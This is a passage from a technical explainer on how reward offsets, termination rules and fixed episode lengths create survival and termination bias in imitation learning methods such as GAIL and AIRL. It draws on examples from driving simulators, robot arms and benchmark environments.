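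The average also changes as the agent learns. In the same example, centring on the agent's steps adds 1.76 per step when 10% of them are A, 0.31 when 60% are, and nothing when 90% are. At γ = 0.99, these offsets have the same effect as penalties of 176, 31 and 0 for ending the episode. The correction is largest when termination bias is strongest, and it disappears when the agent matches the expert.

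This works less well if the average is out of date. Tucker and colleagues trained their discriminator on the agent's last several batches of experience, so their sample included steps from older policies. They also renormalised only after training the discriminator, and they point out that the agent can earn more than the mean in between. An improving agent then has a positive average reward and some reason to prolong its episodes. Updating the average continuously would remove this lag, but it would also steer the agent towards the highest reward per step, as plain centring does with any reward.

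Another choice is whether to include the bonus that many algorithms give for random behaviour. Tucker and colleagues recount that AIRL's ideal reward is log π*(a|s), the log probability that the best policy takes action a in state s. An agent that follows this policy and receives a bonus of −log π*(a|s) gets a total of exactly zero at every step, so continuing is worth the same as ending.

Suppose the best policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Without the entropy bonus, the reward averages −0.64. If the software centres this reward and then adds the bonus, the agent gets an average of 0.64 per step. At γ = 0.99, that has the same effect as a penalty of 64 for ending the episode, so centring has introduced a survival bias that wasn't there before. Centring the sum of the reward and the bonus would avoid this.

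### Normalising advantages and dividing by the spread

Many reinforcement learning programs normalise advantages, which is easy to confuse with reward centring. An action's advantage is the return that follows it minus the estimated value of the state. Algorithms such as PPO make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Before each update, the program may subtract the mean advantage in the batch and divide by the standard deviation.

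Normalising advantages leaves termination bias in place, because the program has already added up the rewards and set the value after termination to zero. Suppose an agent can crash at once for 0 or continue for ten steps at −1 each, and it does each half the time. Without discounting, the state's value is −5, so crashing has an advantage of 5 and continuing has an advantage of −5. Normalising changes these to 1 and −1, so the agent still learns to crash.

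If we add 2 to every reward, continuing is worth 10 and the state's value is 5. The normalised advantages are now −1 for crashing and 1 for continuing. The offset has reversed the agent's preference, and normalising the advantages has not corrected this. Reward centring would have made continuing worth 0 with or without the offset.

Subtracting a constant from every advantage does not change the expected basic policy-gradient update. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the constant's effects on them cancel out on average. The effect of subtracting a constant from every reward does not cancel out when episode lengths differ.

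A third operation is dividing rewards by a standard deviation. Like any positive rescaling, this doesn't change how episodes rank, so the episode worth −0.73 is still worse than leaving. Scherer and colleagues divide both their learned reward and the weight on the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, by the standard deviation of returns in the demonstrations. With a discriminator reward, the standard deviation can shrink as the agent approaches the expert, and dividing by a very small value would then magnify the remaining noise. Christiano and colleagues combined scaling with centring in their work on human preferences, but they had already removed episodes of variable length.

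### A target average for simulated drivers

Konstantinidis and colleagues use an offset to keep their simulated vehicles from crashing or leaving the road on purpose. Vehicles can learn to do this when the neutral reward is negative on average, because ending the episode lets them escape it.

In earlier work, the driving researchers had added 5 to every reward. In their multi-agent simulator they replaced this with an offset that they recompute in every training round n:

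c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n)

Here r_mean(n) is the average neutral reward of the simulated road users in that round, and r_target is a target the engineer chooses. A target of zero would simply centre the reward on the agent's average. The target was 9 for DeepScenario, a dataset recorded mostly in Germany, and 33 for INTERACTION, which covers Germany, China and the United States.

A fixed offset of 5 gives a different incentive to survive with each discriminator. If a weak discriminator outputs D = 0.3 on the agent's steps, the neutral reward is −0.85, and adding 5 makes it 4.15. If a stronger discriminator outputs 0.01, the reward is −4.60, or 0.40 after the shift. If D falls below about 0.0067, the shifted reward is negative and crashing becomes attractive again.

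The simulations last 10 seconds, with five steps per second and a discount factor of 0.95. A vehicle that crashes halfway loses 25 steps, which are worth about 60 in reward with the weak discriminator and 6 with the strong one. With the adaptive offset, the average vehicle loses about 130 at a target of 9 and 477 at a target of 33, whichever discriminator is used. Konstantinidis and colleagues wanted this consistency so that they could compare discriminators and driving models fairly.

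These amounts are large compared with the reward for driving realistically. A step with D = 0.01 earns 1.65 less than a step with D = 0.05, which adds up to about 24 over the same 25 steps. A vehicle would therefore drive much less realistically to avoid a crash. But the offset adds the same amount to every manoeuvre that lasts until the time limit, so the discriminator's output still determines which of those is best.

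To test the change, the researchers trained their older driving model, GraphAIRL, with each kind of offset, seven times per dataset. The position error is the distance between a simulated road user and its recorded counterpart at the end of the simulation. The collision rates for the DeepScenario test count collisions with other vehicles:

| Test | Offset | Collisions | Left the road | Position error |
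|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario | fixed, 5 | 1.09% | 0.70% | 7.86 m |
| DeepScenario | adaptive | 0.67% | 0.61% | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION | fixed, 5 | 1.38% | 0.36% | 8.51 m |
| INTERACTION | adaptive | 0.70% | 0.30% | 9.05 m |
| Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION | fixed, 5 | 5.54% | 4.12% | 16.05 m |
| Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION | adaptive | 3.24% | 3.89% | 14.44 m |

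Collisions fell in all three tests. On DeepScenario, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists also fell, from 0.79% to 0.42%. The results for realism are mixed. The position error fell clearly when the model was tested on an unfamiliar dataset and hardly changed on DeepScenario, but it rose by half a metre on INTERACTION. That rise is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may partly be chance. The combined score that weighs accuracy against collisions also became slightly worse on INTERACTION.

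It is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting the offset. The average neutral reward is at most zero when the discriminator is fully trained, so a target of 9 needs an offset of at least 9, and a target of 33 needs an offset of at least 33, more than six times the old constant. The researchers did not test fixed offsets this large, and a larger reward for surviving might have reduced collisions without adaptation.

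They chose the targets by trying every odd number from 1 to 39, with five runs for each. Higher targets made the vehicles more robust, with the largest gains at the low end. As the target increased, the position error fell at first, since a vehicle that stays on the road can get closer to where the recorded driver went. It later rose again, as the driving became safer but less realistic. The rise began at about 9 on DeepScenario, and the best compromise on INTERACTION was 33. The sweep did not include a target of zero, which is plain centring, but the weaker results at the lowest targets suggest that it would not have been enough.

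Advantage normalisation, which the researchers also use, may contribute to the loss of realism at high targets. When surviving is worth hundreds of points, differences in crash risk account for most of the spread in the advantages. Dividing by that spread shrinks the part that comes from the discriminator. The researchers do not test this explanation.

The recordings do not determine the target. The chosen targets for the German recordings and INTERACTION differ by a factor of almost four, although the German drivers presumably care no less about surviving. A vehicle that matched the human drivers perfectly would have a neutral reward of zero, but it would receive an average of 9 or 33 per step, depending on the dataset. The method therefore sets the strength of a survival bias and holds it steady, which is reasonable in a simulator where every early end is a failure.

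A positive target would be the wrong choice in a task where a good agent should stop. Two *DERAIL* tasks differ only in whether each step earns +1 or −1, and a positive target would make the agent continue until the time limit in both. That is the best policy when each step earns +1 and the worst when each step earns −1.

### A maximum of zero for robot arms

Robot arms that assemble or insert parts need the opposite incentive, because their episodes end on success. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, found that their learned reward suited such tasks poorly because it was usually positive. Their method first fits a policy q to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning and then computes a reward from it:

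r(s, a) = α[log q(a|s) − log p(a|s)]

The policy p chooses uniformly among all actions, and α scales the reward. Suppose the action is one number between −1 and 1, so p has a density of 0.5 everywhere, and let α = 1. If q has a density of 5 at the demonstrated action, that action has a reward of log 10, or 2.30. An action with a density of 0.05 in the same state has a reward of −2.30. The researchers design q to return to the uniform policy in states unlike any in the demonstrations, so every action there has a reward of about zero.

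This reward comes from reversing a standard formula. When an agent maximises its return minus a penalty for departing from p, its best policy is

q(a|s) = p(a|s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/α)

Solving for Q − V gives the reward above, which is therefore the advantage under that penalised objective. If the cloned policy is the expert's, this reward equals the expert's true reward plus a potential-based shaping term. Using it also makes the cloned policy optimal at the start, so further training should refine the policy instead of first destroying it.

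The formula also explains why the rewards tend to be positive. Averaged over the cloned policy's own actions, the reward is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which is never negative. The original penalty for departing from p would cancel this average, making continuing worth zero. But Watson and colleagues found that training with this penalty made the policy diverge, so they penalised departures from the cloned policy instead. That penalty is zero for the cloned policy, so its average reward stays positive. A robot can then earn more by continuing familiar movements than by completing the task.

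To prevent this, they subtract an upper bound on the reward. They set a minimum variance σ² for the policy's predictions, which limits how high its density can rise. With α equal to 1 divided by the number of action dimensions, the bound is

r(s, a) ≤ −½ log(πσ²/2) + k

In this formula, π is the constant 3.14. The first term compares the peak density of a normal distribution with variance σ² to the uniform density of ½. The constant k depends on how the software limits the function that keeps actions between −1 and 1. After the subtraction, no reward is positive, so delaying termination never raises the return.

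The minimum variance affects the size of the penalty for each step. Leaving k aside, the bound is 2.08 for σ² = 0.01 and 4.38 for σ² = 0.0001. At γ = 0.99, the difference of 2.30 per step has the same effect as an extra reward of 230 for finishing, a number that the demonstrations do not determine either.

Scherer and colleagues instead subtract the highest demonstrated reward, which is usually lower than this bound. The highest-scoring demonstrated step then has a reward of zero, so a robot that could repeat it would receive no penalty for the delay, whereas subtracting a looser bound would still penalise it. Scherer and colleagues also restrict the value estimates to between −8 and 0, so no unfinished state can have a higher estimated value than a finished one.

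Both groups report good results on manipulation tasks. With up to 200 human demonstrations, Watson and colleagues trained simulated arms to lift an object, move a can and fit a square nut, while DAC struggled with the harder tasks. They also compared the shifted reward with a constant negative reward, and the shifted reward did as well or better, especially with few demonstrations. Both rewards favour finishing early, so this comparison measures the value of the learned differences between actions. It did not include the unshifted reward.

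Scherer and colleagues used the method to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. They trained a smaller policy and averaged its actions with the large model's. One of their comparisons gave an agent a constant reward of −1 per step until it succeeded. It had the same network design, cloned starting policy and initial data. The table shows median success rates:

| Task | pi-0.5 alone | Shifted learned reward | Constant −1 |
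|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 78% | 98% | 5% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 80% | 10% |
| Threading | 14% | 92% | 0% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 27% | 0% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 12% |

The shift cannot explain the gap between the last two columns, because the constant reward also penalises every step. Only one of the agents received a reward with information about the expert's actions, and that agent was also penalised for departing from the cloned policy. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. ResFit, a competing method that doesn't use the learned reward, reached 94% on Mug Cleanup and 100% on Coffee, though its median on Threading was zero.

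The learned reward also worked on a physical robot, which pushed a cube across a line with a near-perfect success rate after about 28 minutes of practice. Neither paper reports scores for the same method without the shift, so the support for the shift comes from the mathematics and from Watson and colleagues' observation that the positive reward suited these tasks poorly.

The shift depends on success being the only way to end the episode early. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the robot still needs 100 steps to finish. At γ = 0.99, the return from finishing is about −63. If an engineer added a rule that ended the episode whenever the robot dropped the part, the return from dropping it immediately would be −1. The engineer would then have to add a penalty of more than 62 for dropping the part, or let the episode continue after the drop.

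## Fixed episode lengths as a remedy

Choosing an offset for the reward requires knowing whether a good agent should finish early or keep going. An engineer can avoid that decision by making every episode last the same number of steps, T. An offset then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best.

### Converting a task that ends early

The simplest way to convert an environment to fixed-length episodes is to delete the termination rule and let the simulation run until step T. A walking robot that falls then lies on the ground or tries to get up for the remaining steps. Some environments, such as HalfCheetah, need no conversion because their episodes already have a fixed length.

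Other tasks have no sensible continuation after they end. For these tasks, the seals set of test environments, released by Gleave, Freire and colleagues in 2020, includes software that holds the final state. According to seals' *Utilities* page, it keeps returning the last observation, ignores the agent's actions and never reports that the episode has ended. The page suggests it for tasks like Mountain Car, where the car would stay at the flag.

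The earlier options S (two rewards of 3) and L (four rewards of 2) show what this changes. Hold the final state of S for two more steps with a reward of x each, and add c to the reward of all four steps. Without discounting, the returns are

S: 6 + 2x + 4c

L: 8 + 4c

L leads by 2 − 2x whatever the offset c, so S is better if x is above 1. The software's default of zero for x applies to the task's own reward, which a reward-learning algorithm does not use. The learned reward function supplies x instead, so a shift in its overall level moves x along with the other rewards. If an engineer fixed x at zero and learned only the other rewards, S would return 6 + 2c and the bias would come back.

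The held state thus works like an absorbing state with a learned reward, except that it lasts only until step T and still shows how the episode ended. A car at the flag and a robot in lava remain different states, whereas DAC sends both to the same absorbing state.

Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, points out that it is unclear what an agent should do once it has reached the goal. Its actions in the held state have no effect on the environment, but they still affect the output of a discriminator that receives state-action pairs. If the demonstrations record a zero there and the agent outputs arbitrary numbers, the discriminator can tell them apart and penalise the agent for having reached the goal. Recording the same action for both removes the difference.

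An engineer who writes the reward can also reward the steps after a success differently from those after a failure. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) fixes Lunar Lander episodes at 250 steps and gives +1 for each step after a success and −1 for each step after a failure. A landing at step 100 is then followed by a total reward of 150, and one at step 200 by only 50, so the agent still has a reason to land promptly. The paper uses this reward to score the agents, which have to learn their own reward from human-style feedback.

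seals also offers a version that hides the end and restarts the task, so one long episode contains several attempts. An offset still cancels, but the agent may now gain by failing. If the learned reward is higher near the start than in the place where the agent is stuck, a crash is a quick way back.

Converting a task to fixed-length episodes requires an upper limit on how long the task can take. In *why could there be information leak if we do not use fixed horizons*, a 2022 exchange on a question-and-answer site, a user objected that their task could finish well before any limit. The reply was to choose a length T that no episode exceeds and repeat the final state until step T. But if most episodes take 50 steps and a few take 1,000, T has to be 1,000, and repeated states make up 95% of a typical episode.

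### What termination rules give away

The imitation library's documentation recommends fixed episode lengths mainly because of how researchers test algorithms. According to the documentation, an algorithm can solve Cart Pole or Mountain Car by learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward. Any positive constant reward makes the agent keep the pole up in Cart Pole, and any negative one makes it drive the car to the flag in Mountain Car. An algorithm that chose the sign at random would have an adequate reward for each task half the time, and its success would predict very little about its performance on a task without such a helpful termination rule.

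The documentation adds that a reward formula with the right bias can make an algorithm look better than an unbiased one, or make two implementations of the same algorithm look different. Its main example is the score that agents reached on Hopper with an untrained discriminator.

Dsouza tested how well an agent can learn from this information alone. She removed the part of GAIL's training that uses the expert's data, which left a network that gave a negative reward to every image. On several mazes, some three-dimensional, agents trained on this reward quickly learned to reach the goal. Agents trained with the demonstrations failed, perhaps because trying to match the expert interfered with the simpler incentive to finish. In a room where both the goal and a strip of lava ended the episode, agents trained without demonstrations also failed.

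Dsouza describes the network's output as constant, but she also tried several fixed constants as rewards and could not get them to work. The network's output probably changed during training in some way that helped, so the experiment does not cleanly test a constant reward. She also used only three runs per task.

Learning a reward for the absorbing state corrects the bias, but termination still leaks information about the task. In Cart Pole, an algorithm with this correction only needs to discover that the expert's episodes terminate less often than the agent's. According to the library's documentation, the correction lets all algorithms exploit this leak equally. If episodes have a fixed length, the algorithm has to learn from the demonstrations that an upright pole is better than a fallen one.

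Information about the reward can leak through more than the episode's end. Dsouza mentions that some environments report separately whether an episode timed out or succeeded, and training software may read these reports. Atari games also display the score on the screen. The "renovated" versions of standard tasks in seals remove episode boundaries and visible scores, and add to the observation whatever the agent needs to work out the true reward.

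This argument is strongest for benchmarks. An engineer who wants a working robot and has a reliable rule for detecting falls has little reason to withhold it from the training algorithm. But the robot's score would not show that the algorithm can learn tasks for which nobody has written such a rule.

By default, imitation refuses to train GAIL, AIRL or its method for learning from human comparisons when episode lengths vary. A user can override the error with the setting *allow_variable_horizon*, and the documentation accepts three reasons for doing so:

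- The user wants to study the bias itself, for instance by comparing fixed and variable lengths.
- The user only wants to check that the code runs.
- The termination rule is trivial compared with the task, as when an episode ends if a robot falls over but the robot has to solve a Rubik's cube. The user should then disclose the leak prominently.

The check does not apply to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the agent visits. Both learn from individual steps and never add up rewards over an episode, so they cannot exploit its length.

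Hiding the end of an episode with a fixed length does not make a learned reward accurate. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with rewards from a vision-language model that uses a video and a written instruction to classify whether a task has succeeded. On a nut-assembly task, an agent collected more and more reward without completing the task, because the model classified partial progress as success. Rewriting the instruction using a few demonstrations reduced such errors.

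### Two tasks that differ only in sign

*DERAIL* tests directly for survival bias and termination bias with a pair of tasks, one giving +1 per step and the other −1. Each task has three states, and the agent can either move to the final state after two steps or alternate between the other two until step 10. The best agent therefore stays for all ten steps in the first task and leaves after two in the second. Freire, Gleave and colleagues trained each algorithm 15 times on each task, for 500,000 steps.

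| Implementation | Rewards of +1 | Rewards of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, imitation library | expert level | worse than random |
| GAIL, Stable Baselines library | expert level | worse than random |
| GAIL, code by Justin Fu | worse than random | expert level |
| Learning from comparisons | random to expert level | random to expert level |

All three versions of GAIL received an optimal expert's demonstrations, which plainly showed whether to stay or leave, but each version did the same thing in both tasks. Fu's code would have ranked last on a benchmark made up only of tasks like Cart Pole and first on one made up only of mazes. The imitation library, whose documentation now warns about the problem, was one of the versions that failed.

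Agents that choose at random stay for 3.875 steps on average. On *DERAIL*'s scale, where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, an agent that always stays in the −1 task therefore scores −3.27, although the published results cut this off at −1. An agent that always leaves in the +1 task scores −0.31. Both agents do worse than random because they consistently choose the wrong action.

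The results for comparisons have a different cause. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored termination. Every clip within a task had the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information and the reward network kept its random starting values. Whether the agent stayed or left depended on the sign of those values. When clips have equal length, the Bradley–Terry model cannot determine a constant added to every reward, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped.

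If we hold the third state until step 10, the expert's preference about duration becomes a preference between states, so the demonstrations contain the missing information in a form a discriminator can use. In the −1 task, the expert now spends one step in each of the first two states and eight in the third. In the +1 task, it spends five steps in each of the first two and none in the third.

### What a fixed length costs

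Holding or continuing an episode after it would normally end uses up training steps. Suppose an untrained humanoid falls after 30 steps and cannot get up. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, 97% of the early data come from a robot on the ground. A million steps then contain 1,000 attempts at walking, compared with about 33,000 if each episode ended at the fall.

*MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated animals, including a rat and a fruit fly, to reproduce recorded movements. It ends an episode early when the body's position, orientation or joint angles depart too far from the recording, to avoid collecting data in states from which the animal cannot recover. The termination rule therefore also measures how well the agent is imitating, which is the kind of information leak that the imitation library's developers object to. This trade-off may be a good one for a researcher who wants a model of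 a rat's movements.

Many real tasks also need a rule for when to stop. *FORGE* (2024) found that, in robot tasks involving a lot of physical contact, stopping after a fixed time caused longer delays than letting the policy predict when it had succeeded, particularly when the designer wanted a high success rate. A fixed limit has to be long enough for slow attempts, so the robot has to wait after quick ones. This comparison concerns robots in use, so an engineer could still train with episodes of equal length and add a separate success predictor afterwards.

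The right choice can differ between tasks in the same benchmark. In *AnyBody* (2025), which tests policies on different robot arms, the reaching task has a fixed length. The arm is often still moving when it arrives, and continuing the episode encourages it to settle at the target instead of briefly touching it. The pushing task ends as soon as the object crosses a line, since further steps would add nothing.

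Fixed episode lengths also leave open how to count success. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on a video-language model's judgments, hides success and termination signals from the agent during training. Its evaluation episodes run for a fixed number of steps and count as successes if the success condition holds at any moment, so a robot that lifts an object and then drops it passes. This may be a reasonable way to measure whether a robot has learned to lift, but it provides little evidence about whether the robot has learned when to stop.

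A fixed episode length also doesn't correct errors in how the learned reward ranks states. An agent can still linger near a goal if the reward there is higher than the reward for finishing. GAIL's lunar lander did something similar, hovering in episodes that all had the same length.

### The value of the last few steps

A fixed length creates a difficulty of its own if the training software treats the time limit as a termination. The value after the last step is then zero. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state in an endless task is worth 100. With n steps left, it is worth only

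(1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01

This is 63.4 with 100 steps left, 9.6 with ten left and 1 with one left. An agent that cannot observe how many steps remain cannot tell these situations apart, because the observation may be identical in all of them.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens to the value estimate. On most steps the algorithm adjusts V(s) towards r + γV(s′), but on the last step it adjusts V(s) towards r alone. The estimate settles at a compromise between these targets. If an agent stays in a single state for episodes of 100 steps, one visit in every hundred is the last, and the estimate satisfies

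V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives about 50. That is too low at the start of the episode and much too high near the end.

The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's observation. The value function becomes V(s, T − t), and its correct value after the last step is zero. Gymnasium includes a wrapper that adds either the number of steps remaining or a normalised time between 0 and 1.

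In a small example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can stay in state A for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for +1, but every later step in B gives −1. The best policy is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent that can observe the time can learn this and score 1, but an agent that can't does best by staying in A and scoring 0.

If the limit exists only to give the agent fresh starting points, Pardo and colleagues hide the remaining time from the agent and bootstrap past the limit. The target is then r + γV(s′) even on the last step, unless the task itself has ended. The two remedies produce different behaviour in a grid world with a limit of three steps, where reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, reaching another gives 20, and each move gives −1. An agent that sees the remaining time goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. An agent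 that bootstraps past the limit always heads for the corner with the reward of 50, however far away it is.

On Hopper, agents with a clock and a limit of 300 steps learned to dive forward at the end of the episode. This gained them a little distance, and the fall came too late to reduce their reward. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The dive is optimal under the time limit but would be a mistake if the episode continued. In another test, they trained agents on episodes of at most 200 steps and then let them hop for up to a million. Agents that treated the limit as a termination never got beyond 7,238 steps. Agents that bootstrapped past it reached the full million steps, more than two hours of hopping, on seven occasions.

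Bootstrapping also works for other interruptions that are not part of the task, such as a person pressing a stop button. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a stop has a reward of −1, and the target for that step is −1 + γV(s′). If the next state has a value of 50 and γ = 0.99, the target is 48.5, compared with −1 without bootstrapping. But bootstrapping cannot replace the experience that an interruption prevents. When false alarms stopped about 99% of otherwise good episodes of Lunar Lander, the trained agents' success rate fell from 99% to 61%. The researchers attribute the fall to the agents no longer seeing later states.

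### When the learned reward has no clock

Most learned rewards depend on the state and action but not on the time. This causes no problem if the software bootstraps past every time limit and nothing else ends an episode. The agent is then in effect solving an endless task, where the same behaviour earns the same reward at any time and plain reward centring is safe. If a crash still counts as a termination, adding a constant to the reward can again change which behaviour is optimal.

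Suppose instead that the limit is part of the task, and that the agent observes the time remaining but the reward function does not depend on it. If a fall reduces the reward for each remaining step by 1, then at γ = 0.99 it lowers the discounted return by 63.4 with 100 steps left and by 9.6 with ten left. The learned per-step penalty is the same at both times, but the agent has less reason to avoid falling as the limit approaches. Experts who intended to keep going would not have taken less care near the end.

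A reward function that doesn't take time as an input also cannot express a preference that depends on time. In another task from Pardo and colleagues, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars can wait or risk overtaking, and overtaking makes sense mainly when time is short. Suppose experts overtake on 30% of their visits to some position, always late in the episode. A discriminator without time as an input would be unable to distinguish this from overtaking at random on 30% of visits.

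Giving the reward function the clock too would let it learn the difference, and this does not reopen the problem of the offset. If the reward contains an arbitrary amount c(t) that depends only on the time step, every T-step episode gains

c(0) + γc(1) + … + γ^(T−1)c(T−1)

When all episodes have the same length, a reward offset is harmless even if it changes from step to step, because the offsets add up to the same total for every policy.

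If neither the agent's observations nor the reward depends on the time step, and the software treats time-outs as terminations, a form of survival bias can return through the value estimates. Suppose the reward is 1 everywhere, and one state is always visited with ten steps left and another with 100. Their learned values are about 9.6 and 63.4. If the agent later has to choose between them at the same time step, they are equally good, but it will prefer the one it used to visit early in the episode. The goal is likely to be among the states visited late, which are undervalued. This error would disappear if the average reward were zero, so the level of the reward can still affect what an agent learns even when it cannot change which policy is best.

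### Demonstrations that a limit cuts short

A recording that stops at a time limit doesn't show that the expert wanted to stop. An engineer who pads demonstrations to length T should therefore repeat the final state only after a true termination. If a running robot's demonstration reaches a time limit at step 200 and the software repeats its last frame for 800 steps, the discriminator learns to treat being frozen in mid-stride as typical expert behaviour.

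Leaving such a recording short is better, but this causes a problem if the discriminator's input includes a clock. If the expert's data stop at step 200 and the agent's episodes run to 1,000, the discriminator will learn to classify every later step as the agent's from the clock alone. The agent then gets low rewards for those steps however well it runs. The engineer can either cut the agent's episodes to 200 steps and bootstrap past the limit, or leave the clock out.

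Even without a clock, recordings of the expert may lack the later stages of a task. If reaching a door takes 300 steps and the recordings stop after 200, every state near the door looks unlike the expert's recorded states. Bootstrapping extends the value estimates past the limit, but the reward function is still learned without data on what the expert would have done there.

The expert's behaviour may also depend on the time limit. An expert hopper trained on 300-step episodes, with a clock as input, ends its demonstrations with a dive. An agent that learns from these demonstrations and bootstraps past the limit treats the dive as ordinary expert behaviour, but unlike the expert, it has to account for what happens after the fall.
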